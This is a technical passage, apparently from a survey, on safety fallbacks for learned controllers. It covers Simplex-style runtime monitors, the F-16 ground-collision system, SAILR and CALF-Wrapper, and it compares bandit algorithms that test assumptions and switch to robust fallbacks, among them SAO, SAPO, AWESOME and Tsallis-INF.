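The recoverable regions computed in practice are usually too small for a similar reason. Many controlled systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, and no algorithm can compute the exact set of reachable states for all such systems. Verification tools therefore compute a larger set guaranteed to contain them all. The excess grows as the calculation extends further into the future, until the larger set includes an unsafe state and the proof fails, even though the fallback would have been safe.

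Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate this with a toy system in which a number must stay between −3 and 8, and the base policy tries to keep it as high as possible. The first proof covers only the range from −1 to 2, so the fallback takes over whenever the number is about to exceed 2, although the real limit is 8.

### Handing control back

A needless switch does less harm if it is short. Returning control to the base policy, which engineers call *reverse switching*, can therefore reduce the loss per false alarm and raise the break-even rate.

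The simplest version returns control as soon as the base policy's command passes the test again. But then the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the boundary of the region, which wears out motors and makes the ride unpleasant. Alternatively, the fallback can stay in control until a release condition is met, such as the vehicle reaching a particular position or a person checking it.

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses different rules for switching a self-driving car to its fallback and for switching back. The car switches to the fallback based on a quick comparison of the two controllers' expected speed and collision risk over the next step. To decide whether to switch back, it simulates many possible futures, including changes in weather and traffic, and picks the option with the best long-run score. This calculation can be slow because the safer controller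 is already driving. The score includes a penalty for switching back that grows with the number of switches already made. Switching to the fallback carries no such penalty, so the penalty never makes the car less likely to do so. In a driving simulator, this scheme led to fewer collisions and better performance than the alternatives tested. However, the risk estimates came from a neural network trained on earlier simulations, so the proof that motivated Simplex is available only if someone adds a verified rule for switching to the fallback.

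### Proving more while the system runs

The other remedy is to prevent needless switches by enlarging the region. Maderbacher and colleagues do this with *proofs on demand*. When the base policy proposes a command that would leave $R$, the program tries to prove that the fallback could handle the resulting states. If the proof succeeds, the program adds those states to $R$ and lets the base policy continue. In the toy system, this extends the proven range from 2 to 4.

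At 6, no such proof exists, because a gap in the fallback's rules would let the number keep rising past 8. The program then searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the proven region. It finds that two "down" commands are enough and adds them to the fallback as a patch. One more repair extends the proven region to 8, so the base policy can now use the full range that the safety rule allows.

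They tested the method on a simulated racing car whose fallback steers to the middle of the track and stops. To avoid proving one state at a time, the program enlarges each new state into a small box and tries to prove the whole box safe. With the smallest boxes, it made 2,945 extensions in 15,000 control cycles, and the fallback intervened 123 times. With boxes four times as wide, it needed only 803 extensions, but more of the attempted proofs failed and the fallback intervened 268 times.

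A proof took less than a second, while the ordinary test for switching took about 10 milliseconds. If the car can't wait for the proof, it has to switch to the fallback and use the result on a later lap. Repairs were much slower. A simulation of ten laps with repairs took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so repairs should be done before the car drives.

Proofs on demand don't remove the switches to the fallback that are needed. In another test, a base policy poured water into a pair of tanks at a constant high rate. The program soon had no proofs left to do, but the fallback still had to keep closing the valve to prevent an overflow.

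### A fallback that nobody has verified

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that verifies individual plans instead of relying on a verified fallback controller. The monitor always stores one plan, a sequence of commands that it has already found will keep the system safe forever, such as pulling over and staying there.

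At each step the base policy proposes one command, and the fallback extends it into a complete plan that begins with that command. The monitor simulates the new plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan, and the system carries out the proposed command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the stored plan, which is still safe. The proof needs only a correct check, an accurate model of the system and a safe plan to start with, so neither controller has to be correct.

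Mehmood and colleagues also prove what they call *transparency*, a result about false alarms. The base policy stays in control at every step if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. In practice, the fallback sometimes misses a safe plan that exists, and each miss causes a needless switch.

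In simulations of Black-Box Simplex, groups of F-16 fighters flew towards the centre of a circle from all sides. The fallback used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, just above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the networks on their own were safe but sent the aircraft on unnecessarily wide detours, with a smallest gap of 5,342 feet. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much straighter, with a smallest gap of 1,600 feet.

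With fifteen aircraft, the smallest gap was 1,500.5 feet, only six inches more than the required 1,500. Keeping that margin depends on the simulation being almost exactly right, but a small error would break the rule without endangering anyone, because a near collision is usually defined as a gap of 500 feet. Computing time may be a tighter limit. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a single processor handling all fifteen in turn would simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. Faster code would help, and a late check causes only a needless switch to the fallback.

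### When an F-16 takes over from its pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

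In this system, the base policy is a human pilot and the fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now. If that path comes within some margin of the terrain, the computer starts the manoeuvre, which ends as soon as the aircraft is clear.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. The first requirement covers cases where the fallback itself would be dangerous. For example, the manoeuvre must not start during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a system that Auto GCAS relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation sensor, the manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the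 ground. A safety proof covers only the dangers it considers, so a pull-up that provably avoids terrain can still hit a tanker aircraft.

The rule against interfering determines when the system takes over. Engineers measure the time left before even an immediate pull-up would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their choices, the designers concluded that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds left wouldn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 1,000 feet in 1.5 seconds.

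When the fallback is optimal, an earlier alarm is at least as good as a later one. But if the fallback only prevents a crash, it is usually better to wait until the last moment it still works, as long as the pilot can make better use of the time. The computer can calculate that moment because the pull-up is simple and predictable. Waiting also reduces false alarms, since more of the pilots who were going to pull up anyway will have done so.

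Interference matters so much because pilots can turn the system off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The false alarm would then also remove the system's protection from every later flight. Pilots who want to fly very low can also choose a setting with smaller margins, which interrupts them less often but protects them less.

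### What false alarms cost a learning system

So far the base policy has been fixed. If it learns while the fallback guards it, false alarms also affect what it learns. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) bound the resulting loss in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Their method, SAILR, lets a fallback interrupt a policy during training and removes the fallback when training ends.

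While the system trains, the fallback steps in whenever the policy proposes an action that is too risky. The learning algorithm treats this as the end of the run, with a penalty of one point, so the policy learns to avoid interruptions. After training, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ acts alone. One compares it with any other policy $\pi_c$, for instance the best safe policy. If each step earns between 0 and 1, then

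$$V(\pi_c) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best possible score in the training problem, penalties included, not the model error. $P$ is the discounted probability that the fallback would have interrupted the comparison policy $\pi_c$. A first interruption at step $T$ is weighted by $\gamma^{T+1}$, so earlier interruptions count more.

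If the comparison policy never comes to harm, every interruption of it is a false alarm, and $P$ measures how often and how early these happen. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ points. If $P$ is 0.01, the loss is at most $2 \times 0.01/0.01 = 2$ points out of 100, plus $\varepsilon$. For example, $P$ is about 0.01 if the fallback interrupts 1% of runs at the start, or 10% of runs around step 230.

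The proof compares scores in the training problem with true returns. An interruption lowers the comparison policy's training score by at most 101 points, made up of the 100 it could still have earned and the one-point penalty, so that score is at most $101P$ below the policy's true return. The learned policy's training score is at most $\varepsilon$ below the comparison policy's. Its true return is at least as high as its training score, since interruptions can only lower the score. The loss is therefore at most $101P + \varepsilon$, which is 1.01 points plus $\varepsilon$ in the example. The published bound rounds 101 up to 200.

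This loss remains after the fallback is removed, because the learner never finds out what would have followed an interrupted action. If the best route begins with an action that looks dangerous but isn't, the learned policy will permanently avoid that route.

### Comparing risks before interrupting

SAILR decides when to interrupt by comparing two risks. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability, with later accidents counting for less, that the system ends in an unsafe state if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the fallback acts from then on. Let $Q(s,\varphi)$ be the same estimate if the fallback also chooses the first action. The fallback steps in if

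$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varphi) > \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small threshold. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a difference an *advantage*, although here a positive value means extra danger.

A simpler rule would interrupt whenever $Q(s,a)$ exceeds a fixed level, say 10%. Suppose the robot is halfway across a busy road, where the fallback has a 60% chance of an accident and the proposed action has a 55% chance. The simpler rule would switch to the fallback even though it is more dangerous, whereas SAILR would let the base policy act. On a quiet pavement, the fallback might have a risk of 0.1% and the proposed action 8%. The simpler rule would allow the action, but SAILR with a threshold of 1% would interrupt.

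By the performance difference lemma, applied to accidents instead of rewards, the guarded policy's total risk equals the fallback's risk plus the discounted sum of the extra risks from the actions it takes. If no accepted action adds risk, the guarded policy is at least as safe as the fallback. The fallback only has to be safe from the states in which runs begin.

The safety guarantee for the learned policy without its guard is more sensitive to $\varepsilon$. With accurate risk estimates and $\eta = 0$, the policy's accident probability is at most the fallback's plus the same $\varepsilon$ as before. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 is a negligible loss of return, half a point out of 100, but it would allow an accident probability 50 percentage points above the fallback's. A larger penalty for interruptions would reduce this gap. By a more general version of the theorem, raising the penalty from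 one point to 100 would limit the added accident probability to at most half a percentage point, and with $P = 0.01$ the bound on lost return would still be 2 points plus $\varepsilon$. However, training to the same $\varepsilon$ may be harder with so large a penalty.

Wagener and colleagues tried SAILR on two simulated robots. One earned reward for circling quickly but had to stay inside an area smaller than the circle, and its fallback was to brake. The other, a running robot called the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. The robots committed far fewer safety violations while training with SAILR than with methods that build the safety limit into the learning problem. After training, the half-cheetah performed about as well as it did with one of the leading methods of that kind.

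One version of the half-cheetah experiment used a crude rule that interrupted the robot based only on its predicted height. There were no violations during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. This was probably because the rule rejected every available action in some states, so the policy couldn't learn to avoid interruption. A lack of violations under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will behave alone, unless the policy has learned not to need the supervision.

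### A guarantee of reaching the goal

Some engineers want a fallback to guarantee that the task gets done, which is different from guaranteeing that nothing goes wrong on the way. Malaniya and colleagues' CALF-Wrapper takes a fallback that provably reaches a goal and lets a better-performing base policy act part of the time without losing that guarantee.

The method relies on a *critic*, a learned estimate of the base policy's continuation value. It stores a reference value, initially the critic's estimate for the starting state. If the estimate for the current state exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount $\nu$, the base policy acts and the new estimate becomes the reference. Otherwise, the method chooses between the base policy and the fallback at random. The base policy's chance of being chosen starts at a value the designer sets, up to 100%, and shrinks over time. By default,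 the fallback always acts once the system is at the goal.

The guarantee holds because these rules limit how many steps the base policy can take. If the critic's first estimate is −200, its estimates can never exceed 0, and $\nu$ is 0.5, the reference can rise at most 400 times. If the chance of a random step for the base policy starts at 90% and falls by 1% of its value each step, there are at most 90 such steps on average. After the base policy's last step, only the fallback acts, so if the fallback reaches the goal with a probability of at least 95% from every state, the combination does too.

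This argument holds even if the critic is completely wrong, as long as its estimates have an upper limit. A bad critic lowers the return because it lets the base policy act at the wrong steps. But the fallback must be able to reach the goal from *every* state, including any that the base policy leaves it in. This condition fails if, for example, the base policy can leave a delivery robot on its side in a ditch and the fallback can't get it out.

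The method doesn't enforce safety limits along the way. The theorem would still hold if an underwater vehicle crossed a contaminated area and damaged itself before reaching its destination. A designer who also cares about safety en route needs a separate safeguard.

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, steering a robot that can collect a treasure on its way to a goal, and navigating an underwater vehicle around a contaminated zone. The wrapper achieved the highest possible rate of reaching the goal and also performed the tasks well. Adding random errors to the critic substantially reduced the return only when the errors were large.

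Short tests, however, don't show much about a long-run guarantee. If the chance of randomly giving a step to the base policy starts near 100% and falls by only 0.1% of its value each step, it is still about 82% after 200 steps. In a run of that length, the base policy chooses most of the actions, so success depends largely on how good it is. A designer who wants the fallback's reliability within a fixed time has to make the chance fall faster and give up some of the base policy's return.

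### Who supplies the verified fallback

All this assumes that a trustworthy fallback already exists, and getting one is often the hardest part. Mehmood and colleagues note that engineers have no direct method for constructing one for systems with complicated dynamics. On a crowded pavement, it isn't even clear what a fallback would do. The conventional planner that Kim and colleagues tested needed a human rescue at least as often as the best learned controller.

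One reply is that the fallback can start very small. A parked car, an aircraft circling at a safe height and a spacecraft in a stable orbit are all easy to prove safe. The monitor then only has to check that a safe path to such a state exists. Sinha and colleagues' drone uses the same idea when it keeps a landing place within reach. In one of their racing experiments, Maderbacher and colleagues began with a fallback that only stopped cars near the middle of the track and facing along it, and automatic repairs built the rest of the fallback.

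But the proofs are about a model, and they don't hold for a real system that behaves too differently from it. Engineers can build uncertainty into the model, for example by letting every pedestrian move in any direction at up to a certain speed. The set of possible futures then grows, the recoverable region shrinks, and the fallback interrupts more often. If the model lets pedestrians do almost anything, the robot can hardly go anywhere. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a robot that halts on a tram line is in more danger than one that keeps moving.

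SAILR has weaker requirements. Its fallback needs to be reliable only from the starting states, and a learned estimate of the risk can replace the model. However, the guarantee is very sensitive to errors in that estimate. If the estimate is wrong by up to $e$ in any state, the upper limit on the accident probability can rise by $(1+\gamma)e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 percentage points can raise the limit by about 20 percentage points. A designer can avoid this by deliberately using an estimate that consistently overstates the risk, but this may also interrupt more safe actions, which raises $P$ and lowers the return.

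## The view that one should trust first, test, and retreat when a test fails

Bandit theorists, unlike the control engineers, do not need a model of the system for their proofs. Their fallback is a learning algorithm whose guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards. Because it guards against rewards chosen by an adversary, it learns slowly when there is no adversary. They therefore start with a faster algorithm that assumes there is none, test that assumption as data arrive, and switch to the fallback if a test fails.

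### The bandit problem and regret

Suppose a delivery robot can take either the main street or the canal path, and its company scores each trip between 0 and 1. The company never learns what the other route would have scored. This is a *bandit problem* with two *arms*. In general there are $K$ arms and $n$ rounds. In round $t$ the algorithm picks an arm $I_t$ and observes only its reward, $g_{I_t,t}$.

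Rewards are *stochastic* if each arm has a fixed probability distribution and every reward is an independent draw from it. They are *adversarial* if they may follow any sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm. The stochastic assumption can fail without any malice, for example when roadworks make the better route the worse one.

*Regret* is the shortfall from the best single arm:

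$$R_n = \max_i \left(g_{i,1} + \cdots + g_{i,n}\right) - \left(g_{I_1,1} + \cdots + g_{I_n,n}\right).$$

With stochastic rewards, researchers usually calculate regret from the arms' mean rewards instead of the actual rewards. Each play of an arm whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best arm's mean then adds $\Delta$ to the regret. They call $\Delta$ the arm's *gap*.

UCB1, a standard algorithm for stochastic rewards, has regret that grows like $(\log n)/\Delta$. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards, has regret that grows like $\sqrt n$ even on the worst sequence. When $n$ rises from 10,000 to a million, $\sqrt n$ grows tenfold, while $\log n$ grows by only half. But an adversary can make UCB1's regret grow in proportion to $n$, and Exp3 in its original form has regret of about $\sqrt n$ even when the rewards are stochastic. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*,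 asked whether one algorithm could come close to both bounds without knowing which kind of rewards it faced.

### Exploration, exploitation and retreat in SAO

Their algorithm is called SAO, for Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal. Its simplest version has two arms and an adversary who fixes all the rewards in advance. It has three phases:

1. *Exploration.* The algorithm picks each arm with probability 1/2 until one looks clearly better. Call that one arm 1, and let $m$ be the number of rounds this took.
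2. *Exploitation.* In round $t$ the algorithm plays arm 2 with probability $m/(2t)$ and arm 1 otherwise. After each round it checks several *consistency conditions*.
3. *Retreat.* If any condition fails, Exp3.P takes over for good. This is a version of Exp3 whose regret bound holds with high probability and not just on average.

If exploration took 1,000 rounds, arm 2 would get 5% of the plays around round 10,000 and 0.5% around round 100,000. Over a million rounds that adds up to about 3,450 plays.

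The conditions compare two estimates of each arm's average reward. The plain average, $\hat H_i$, covers only the rounds in which the algorithm played arm $i$. The weighted average, $\tilde H_i$, divides each observed reward by the probability that the algorithm would choose that arm in that round, then averages over all $t$ rounds. For example, a reward from arm 2 counts twenty times if the arm had a 5% chance of being chosen. On average, $\tilde H_i$ equals what the arm would have earned per round if the algorithm had always played it, even if the rewards are adversarial.

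Let $C = 12 \ln n$. Exploration ends when the two weighted averages differ by at least $24C/\sqrt t$, and exploitation continues as long as

$$\frac{8C}{\sqrt m} \le \tilde H_1 - \tilde H_2 \le \frac{40C}{\sqrt m}, \qquad |\tilde H_1 - \hat H_1| \le \frac{6C}{\sqrt t}, \qquad |\tilde H_2 - \hat H_2| \le \frac{6C}{\sqrt m}.$$

The first condition requires arm 1 to keep looking better than arm 2 by roughly the same amount. The other conditions require each arm's two estimates to agree. These estimates diverge if the arm's rewards change over time, because the plain average gives more weight to periods when the algorithm played the arm often.

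### Why the conditions must be both strict and loose

An adversary could do a lot of damage before the alarm if the conditions were loose. Strict conditions would trigger false alarms by chance, and the algorithm would then incur Exp3.P's higher regret on runs where the rewards were stochastic all along.

The numbers 8 and 40 come from the stochastic case. When exploration ends, the true gap almost certainly lies between $16C/\sqrt m$ and $32C/\sqrt m$. From then on, the errors in the two weighted averages add up to at most $8C/\sqrt m$, so the estimated gap stays between $8C/\sqrt m$ and $40C/\sqrt m$. The false-alarm rate $f$ over a whole run is at most $1/n$. A false alarm lowers the return by about $\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so false alarms lower the expected return by about $1/\sqrt n$.

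These limits are still strict enough to bound the loss an adversary can cause before the alarm. The weighted averages are almost certainly within $3C/\sqrt t$ of the truth for arm 1 and $3C/\sqrt m$ for arm 2. While the first condition holds, arm 1 has therefore actually earned more than arm 2, so regret is measured against arm 1. The plays of arm 1 lose at most $9C/\sqrt t$ each on average, or $9C\sqrt t$ in total. The plays of arm 2 lose at most $49C/\sqrt m$ each on average, and there are at most about $m \log n$ of them, so they lose about $C\sqrt m \log n$ in total. Since $C$ is proportional to $\log n$, the whole loss before the alarm is of order $\sqrt n \log^2 n$, however late the alarm comes, and even if it never does.

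In the two-arm version, regret is at most of order $\sqrt n \log^2 n$ with adversarial rewards and $(\log^3 n)/\Delta$ with stochastic ones. The second bound follows because exploration lasts about $(C/\Delta)^2$ rounds, the number of plays of arm 2 is at most about $\log n$ times that, and each of those plays adds $\Delta$ to the regret. For $K$ arms, the bounds are of order $\sqrt{nK}\log^{3/2} n \log K$ and $(K/\Delta)\log^2 n \log K$.

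Bubeck and Slivkins describe SAO as a theoretical proof of concept. Its constants are so large that the exploration phase of the two-arm version would last about 24 million rounds even if one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0.

The retreat also relies on the fact that past choices in a bandit problem don't affect future rewards. A thousand trips along the canal path leave both routes as they were. Exp3.P therefore has the same guarantee whenever it takes over, and the total regret is at most the sum of the regrets before and after the switch. This reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that has driven into a ditch, because its past choices limit the rewards it can still get.

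### Repeating a weak test before switching

SAO's stochastic regret is at least a factor of $\log n$ above the optimal $\log n$. To remove that factor, an algorithm can play a bad arm only about $\log n$ times in the whole run. A run divided into stages that double in length has about $\log n$ stages, which leaves only a constant number of bad-arm plays for each, and any test on so few plays will often be wrong.

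*An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) presents SAPO, an algorithm that compensates for an unreliable test by repeating it. SAPO sets an arm aside once the arm looks bad and divides the remaining time into testing phases. In each phase, it checks whether the arm has earned much more than expected from its earlier average. The check gives a false detection in at most 21% of phases if the arm is stochastic, and misses a substantial improvement at most 4% of the time.

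A single detection only starts a new phase. Under this test, SAPO switches to Exp3.P after $15\log(n/\delta)$ detections for the same arm, where $\delta$ sets the acceptable probability of error. With a million rounds and $\delta$ at one in a million, the threshold is 415 detections, and an arm can have at most 850 testing phases. Chance alone would produce an average of at most about 180 detections, so it almost never triggers the switch.

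SAPO limits its losses while the evidence slowly accumulates. After each detection, it halves the maximum length of the next phase, down to a fixed minimum. If a phase ends without a detection, the arm probably earned little, so SAPO gained by avoiding it and can risk doubling the maximum length of the next phase. On average, these gains make up for most of the losses. For a fixed number of arms, SAPO's regret is of order $\log n$ with stochastic rewards and $\sqrt{n \log n}$ with adversarial ones.

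Both are bounds on *pseudo-regret*, a weaker measure than ordinary regret. It compares the algorithm with the arm that has the best average over all runs, rather than with the best arm in each run, so gains in other runs can offset a large loss in a rare one.

### What no algorithm can combine

Auer and Chiang also prove that the weaker measure is necessary. Suppose an algorithm's stochastic pseudo-regret, on two arms with a gap of 1/8, is at most a constant times $(\log n)^\beta$ for some $\beta < 2$. Then for any $\alpha < 1$ and $\epsilon > 0$, and for large enough $n$, some adversarial problem gives it regret of about $n^\alpha/8$ with probability at least about $1/(16n^\epsilon)$. An adversary that can react to the algorithm's choices can force expected regret of at least about $n^{\alpha-\epsilon}/128$. With $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this lower bound grows like $n^{0.9}$,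 far faster than $\sqrt n$.

In the proof, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, while arm 2 gives 3/8 on average. The proof divides the run into phases, each three times as long as the last. An algorithm with so little regret can play arm 2 only about $(\log n)^\beta$ times, so in some phase it plays arm 2 only about $(\log n)^{\beta-1}$ times. From the start of that phase, the adversary raises arm 2's average to 5/8. With so few plays of arm 2, the algorithm has a chance of at least about $n^{-\epsilon}$ of missing the change and spending nearly the whole phase on arm 1, which is now worse. The earlier phases together are at most half as long, so the algorithm's gains in them cannot make up for this loss.

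An algorithm that checks rarely enough to be optimal in ordinary conditions will sometimes miss a change. The $\log^2 n$ in SAO's general bound is roughly what it takes to get a guarantee near $\sqrt n$ that holds on almost every run.

A similar conflict arises when the task is to name the best arm at the end and rewards along the way don't matter. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) proves that no algorithm can have the best possible error rate on all stochastic problems and also be robust to an adversary. Sampling the arms uniformly at random is close to optimal against an adversary. But if there are ten stochastic arms, with the second-best 0.1 behind the best and the other eight 0.5 behind, uniform sampling needs about five times as many rounds as a method that concentrates on the leaders, by the usual measures of difficulty.

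### Retreating to an equilibrium in games

In a game, the test is whether the other players are *stationary*, meaning that they choose their actions with fixed probabilities. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses an average of 0.25 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper. An opponent who plays all three equally often can't be exploited but only breaks even. That mixed strategy is part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

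Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") combines the two. The algorithm starts by playing an equilibrium computed in advance. It then compares how often the players choose each action in each *epoch*, a block of rounds, with the equilibrium frequencies. If they differ too much, it plays a random action and switches to a better one if the others' play favours it. From then on, it compares each epoch with the one before. If these differ too much, someone is still adapting, so the algorithm discards its records and restarts from the equilibrium.

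With fixed thresholds and epochs of fixed length, false alarms would prevent it from ever settling, because a fixed chance of one in each epoch, however small, makes one certain sooner or later. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore lengthen the epochs and tighten the thresholds together. If epoch $t$ has $N_t$ rounds and a threshold of $\epsilon_t$, and the players have $A$ actions in total, they require

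$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{A}{N_t\,\epsilon_t^2}\right) > 0.$$

Each factor is a lower bound on the chance of getting through one epoch without a false alarm. For example, if the chance of a false alarm in epoch $t$ is $0.01/t^2$, the chance of ever having one is below 1.7%. AWESOME has a new chance of never restarting again after every restart, so it eventually settles with probability one. It settles on a best response if the other players eventually become stationary, and on a Nash equilibrium if they all use AWESOME too.

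The theorem does not show how long this takes. The equilibrium is also a weaker fallback than Exp3.P. Playing the equilibrium guarantees the best worst-case result in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but in other games an opponent who deviates from it may hurt both players.

### Getting both bounds without a switch

Researchers soon asked whether a single rule could do well in both worlds with no alarm at all. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, found one that is optimal for pseudo-regret up to constant factors. It works with losses instead of rewards. Let $\hat L_i$ be the estimated total loss of arm $i$, with each observed loss divided by the probability of the play, as in SAO's weighted average. In its simpler form, the algorithm plays arm $i$ in round $t$ with probability

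$$p_i = \frac{t}{(\hat L_i - x)^2},$$

where $x$ is the number below all the estimated losses that makes the probabilities add up to one.

If arm 2 is worse by $\Delta$ per round, its estimated total loss is about $\Delta t$ higher, and the formula gives it a probability of roughly $1/(\Delta^2 t)$. With a gap of 0.1, that is about 0.1% at round 100,000. Like SAO's re-sampling rate, this probability falls in proportion to $1/t$, so over $n$ rounds the algorithm plays arm 2 about $(\log n)/\Delta^2$ times, losing $\Delta$ each time. But if arm 2 starts to do better, its estimated loss falls relative to arm 1's and its probability rises again. The algorithm has no threshold for this and doesn't need to know $n$ in advance.

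Over a million rounds with two arms, the proven upper bound on pseudo-regret is about 5,660 for any adversary and about 750 for stochastic losses with a gap of 0.1. If an adversary alters otherwise stochastic losses by a total of 1,000 points, the bound falls in between, at about 2,400. A one-way switch can't adjust to such intermediate cases, because a short disturbance can set off the alarm and leave the cautious algorithm in control for the rest of the run.

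In simulations with stochastic losses averaging near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular stochastic algorithm. In some adversarial environments, Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while Tsallis-INF's grew only logarithmically.

This is all consistent with Auer and Chiang's lower bound, which concerns ordinary regret. A designer who wants to avoid a disastrous individual run still has a reason to prefer the kind of guarantee SAO gives.

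### Staying near a robust policy

Another way to avoid an all-or-nothing switch is to mix two policies' actions. In *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) study combinations of an unverified learned policy and a robust policy with a worst-case guarantee. They judge a combination by the ratio of its expected cost to the lowest achievable expected cost. A combination is *$k$-consistent* if this ratio is at most $k$ when the learned policy's advice is perfect, and *$l$-robust* if the ratio is at most $l$ however bad the advice is.

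Their algorithm, PROP, takes the action closest to the learned policy's within a certain distance of the robust policy's. In the simplest version, this distance is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the disagreement between the two. If the robust policy would drive at 0.5 metres per second and the learned one at 1.5, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 gives 0.8. Let $B$ be the size of the action space (Li and colleagues call it $\gamma$, which here is the discount factor), and let $\mathrm{ROB}$ be the robust policy's own worst-case ratio. PROP is then

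$$\bigl(1 + O((1-\lambda)B)\bigr)\text{-consistent} \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl(\mathrm{ROB} + O(\lambda B)\bigr)\text{-robust}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ improves the first guarantee and weakens the second. Li and colleagues prove that this version of PROP can't improve on both error terms at once, because a fixed $\lambda$ keeps it away from the better policy even when that policy is perfect.

The trade-off almost disappears if the learned policy also supplies estimates of future cost. After each step, PROP computes

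$$\delta_t = \text{cost just paid} + \text{new estimate of remaining cost} - \text{previous estimate}.$$

If the robot expected to need 20 more minutes, and after one minute it expects to need 22, then $\delta_t = 1 + 22 - 20 = 3$. PROP adds up these errors and reduces the permitted distance in proportion to the total. If each minute of error reduces it by 0.1 metres per second, the permitted distance falls from 1.0 to 0.7 metres per second, so the robot drives at 1.2. This version is 1-consistent and $(\mathrm{ROB} + o(1))$-robust, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

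The running total of errors acts as a monitor with a gradual response. Once the total is large enough, the robust policy has full control, and the learned policy regains influence if later errors are in the opposite direction. As with the verified fallbacks, the robust policy must be able to recover from what the learned one did. Li and colleagues assume that the effect of any disturbance on the robust policy's later behaviour fades quickly enough for the total effect to stay bounded.

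The definitions leave out the most common case, in which advice is slightly wrong. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) warns that even the best possible pair of consistency and robustness guarantees may give little information about performance when the error is small. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with a confidence parameter that the controller learns as it runs.

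### Where a detector is still useful

Some recent algorithms keep the one-way switch. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) studies systems that show a user several options and observe only which one wins. If one option beats every other in direct comparison, the paper's method needs no detector. Often no option does, and the goal is then to find the one with the highest average chance of beating the others. For this goal, the paper uses SAO's pattern of starting with a stochastic method and switching permanently if the data deviate too far.

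Detectors matter more in *Markov decision processes*, where an action affects the next state as well as the reward. If the losses are adversarial but the state transitions are not, a switch may be unnecessary. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) gives a single algorithm whose regret over $T$ episodes is about $\sqrt T$ with adversarial losses and a power of $\log T$ with stochastic ones. These bounds assume that the algorithm knows how likely each action is to lead to each state.

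If an adversary can also change those probabilities, a worst-case fallback is nearly useless. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes learning as impossible in general under such conditions. In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) show that it is possible but extremely slow. With $S$ possible states at each step, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the lowest achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H T}$ after $T$ episodes. For five states, two actions and ten steps, that is $100{,}000\sqrt T$. An episode can't lose much more than ten points, so the bound is no tighter than the maximum possible loss until about 100 million episodes have passed.

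Many environments stay the same for long periods and change only occasionally. A detector is valuable in these environments because the best policy changes too, and an algorithm that only matches the best single policy over the whole run may do badly. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) restarts the learning algorithm whenever it detects a change. At regular intervals it inserts a *probing episode* of random actions, whose data it uses only for detection. Without these episodes, a good learner would miss changes in bad actions because it soon stops trying them. If the changes are far enough apart and the probes can reach the affected states, the regret compared with the best policy for each episode is nearly as low as any algorithm can achieve.

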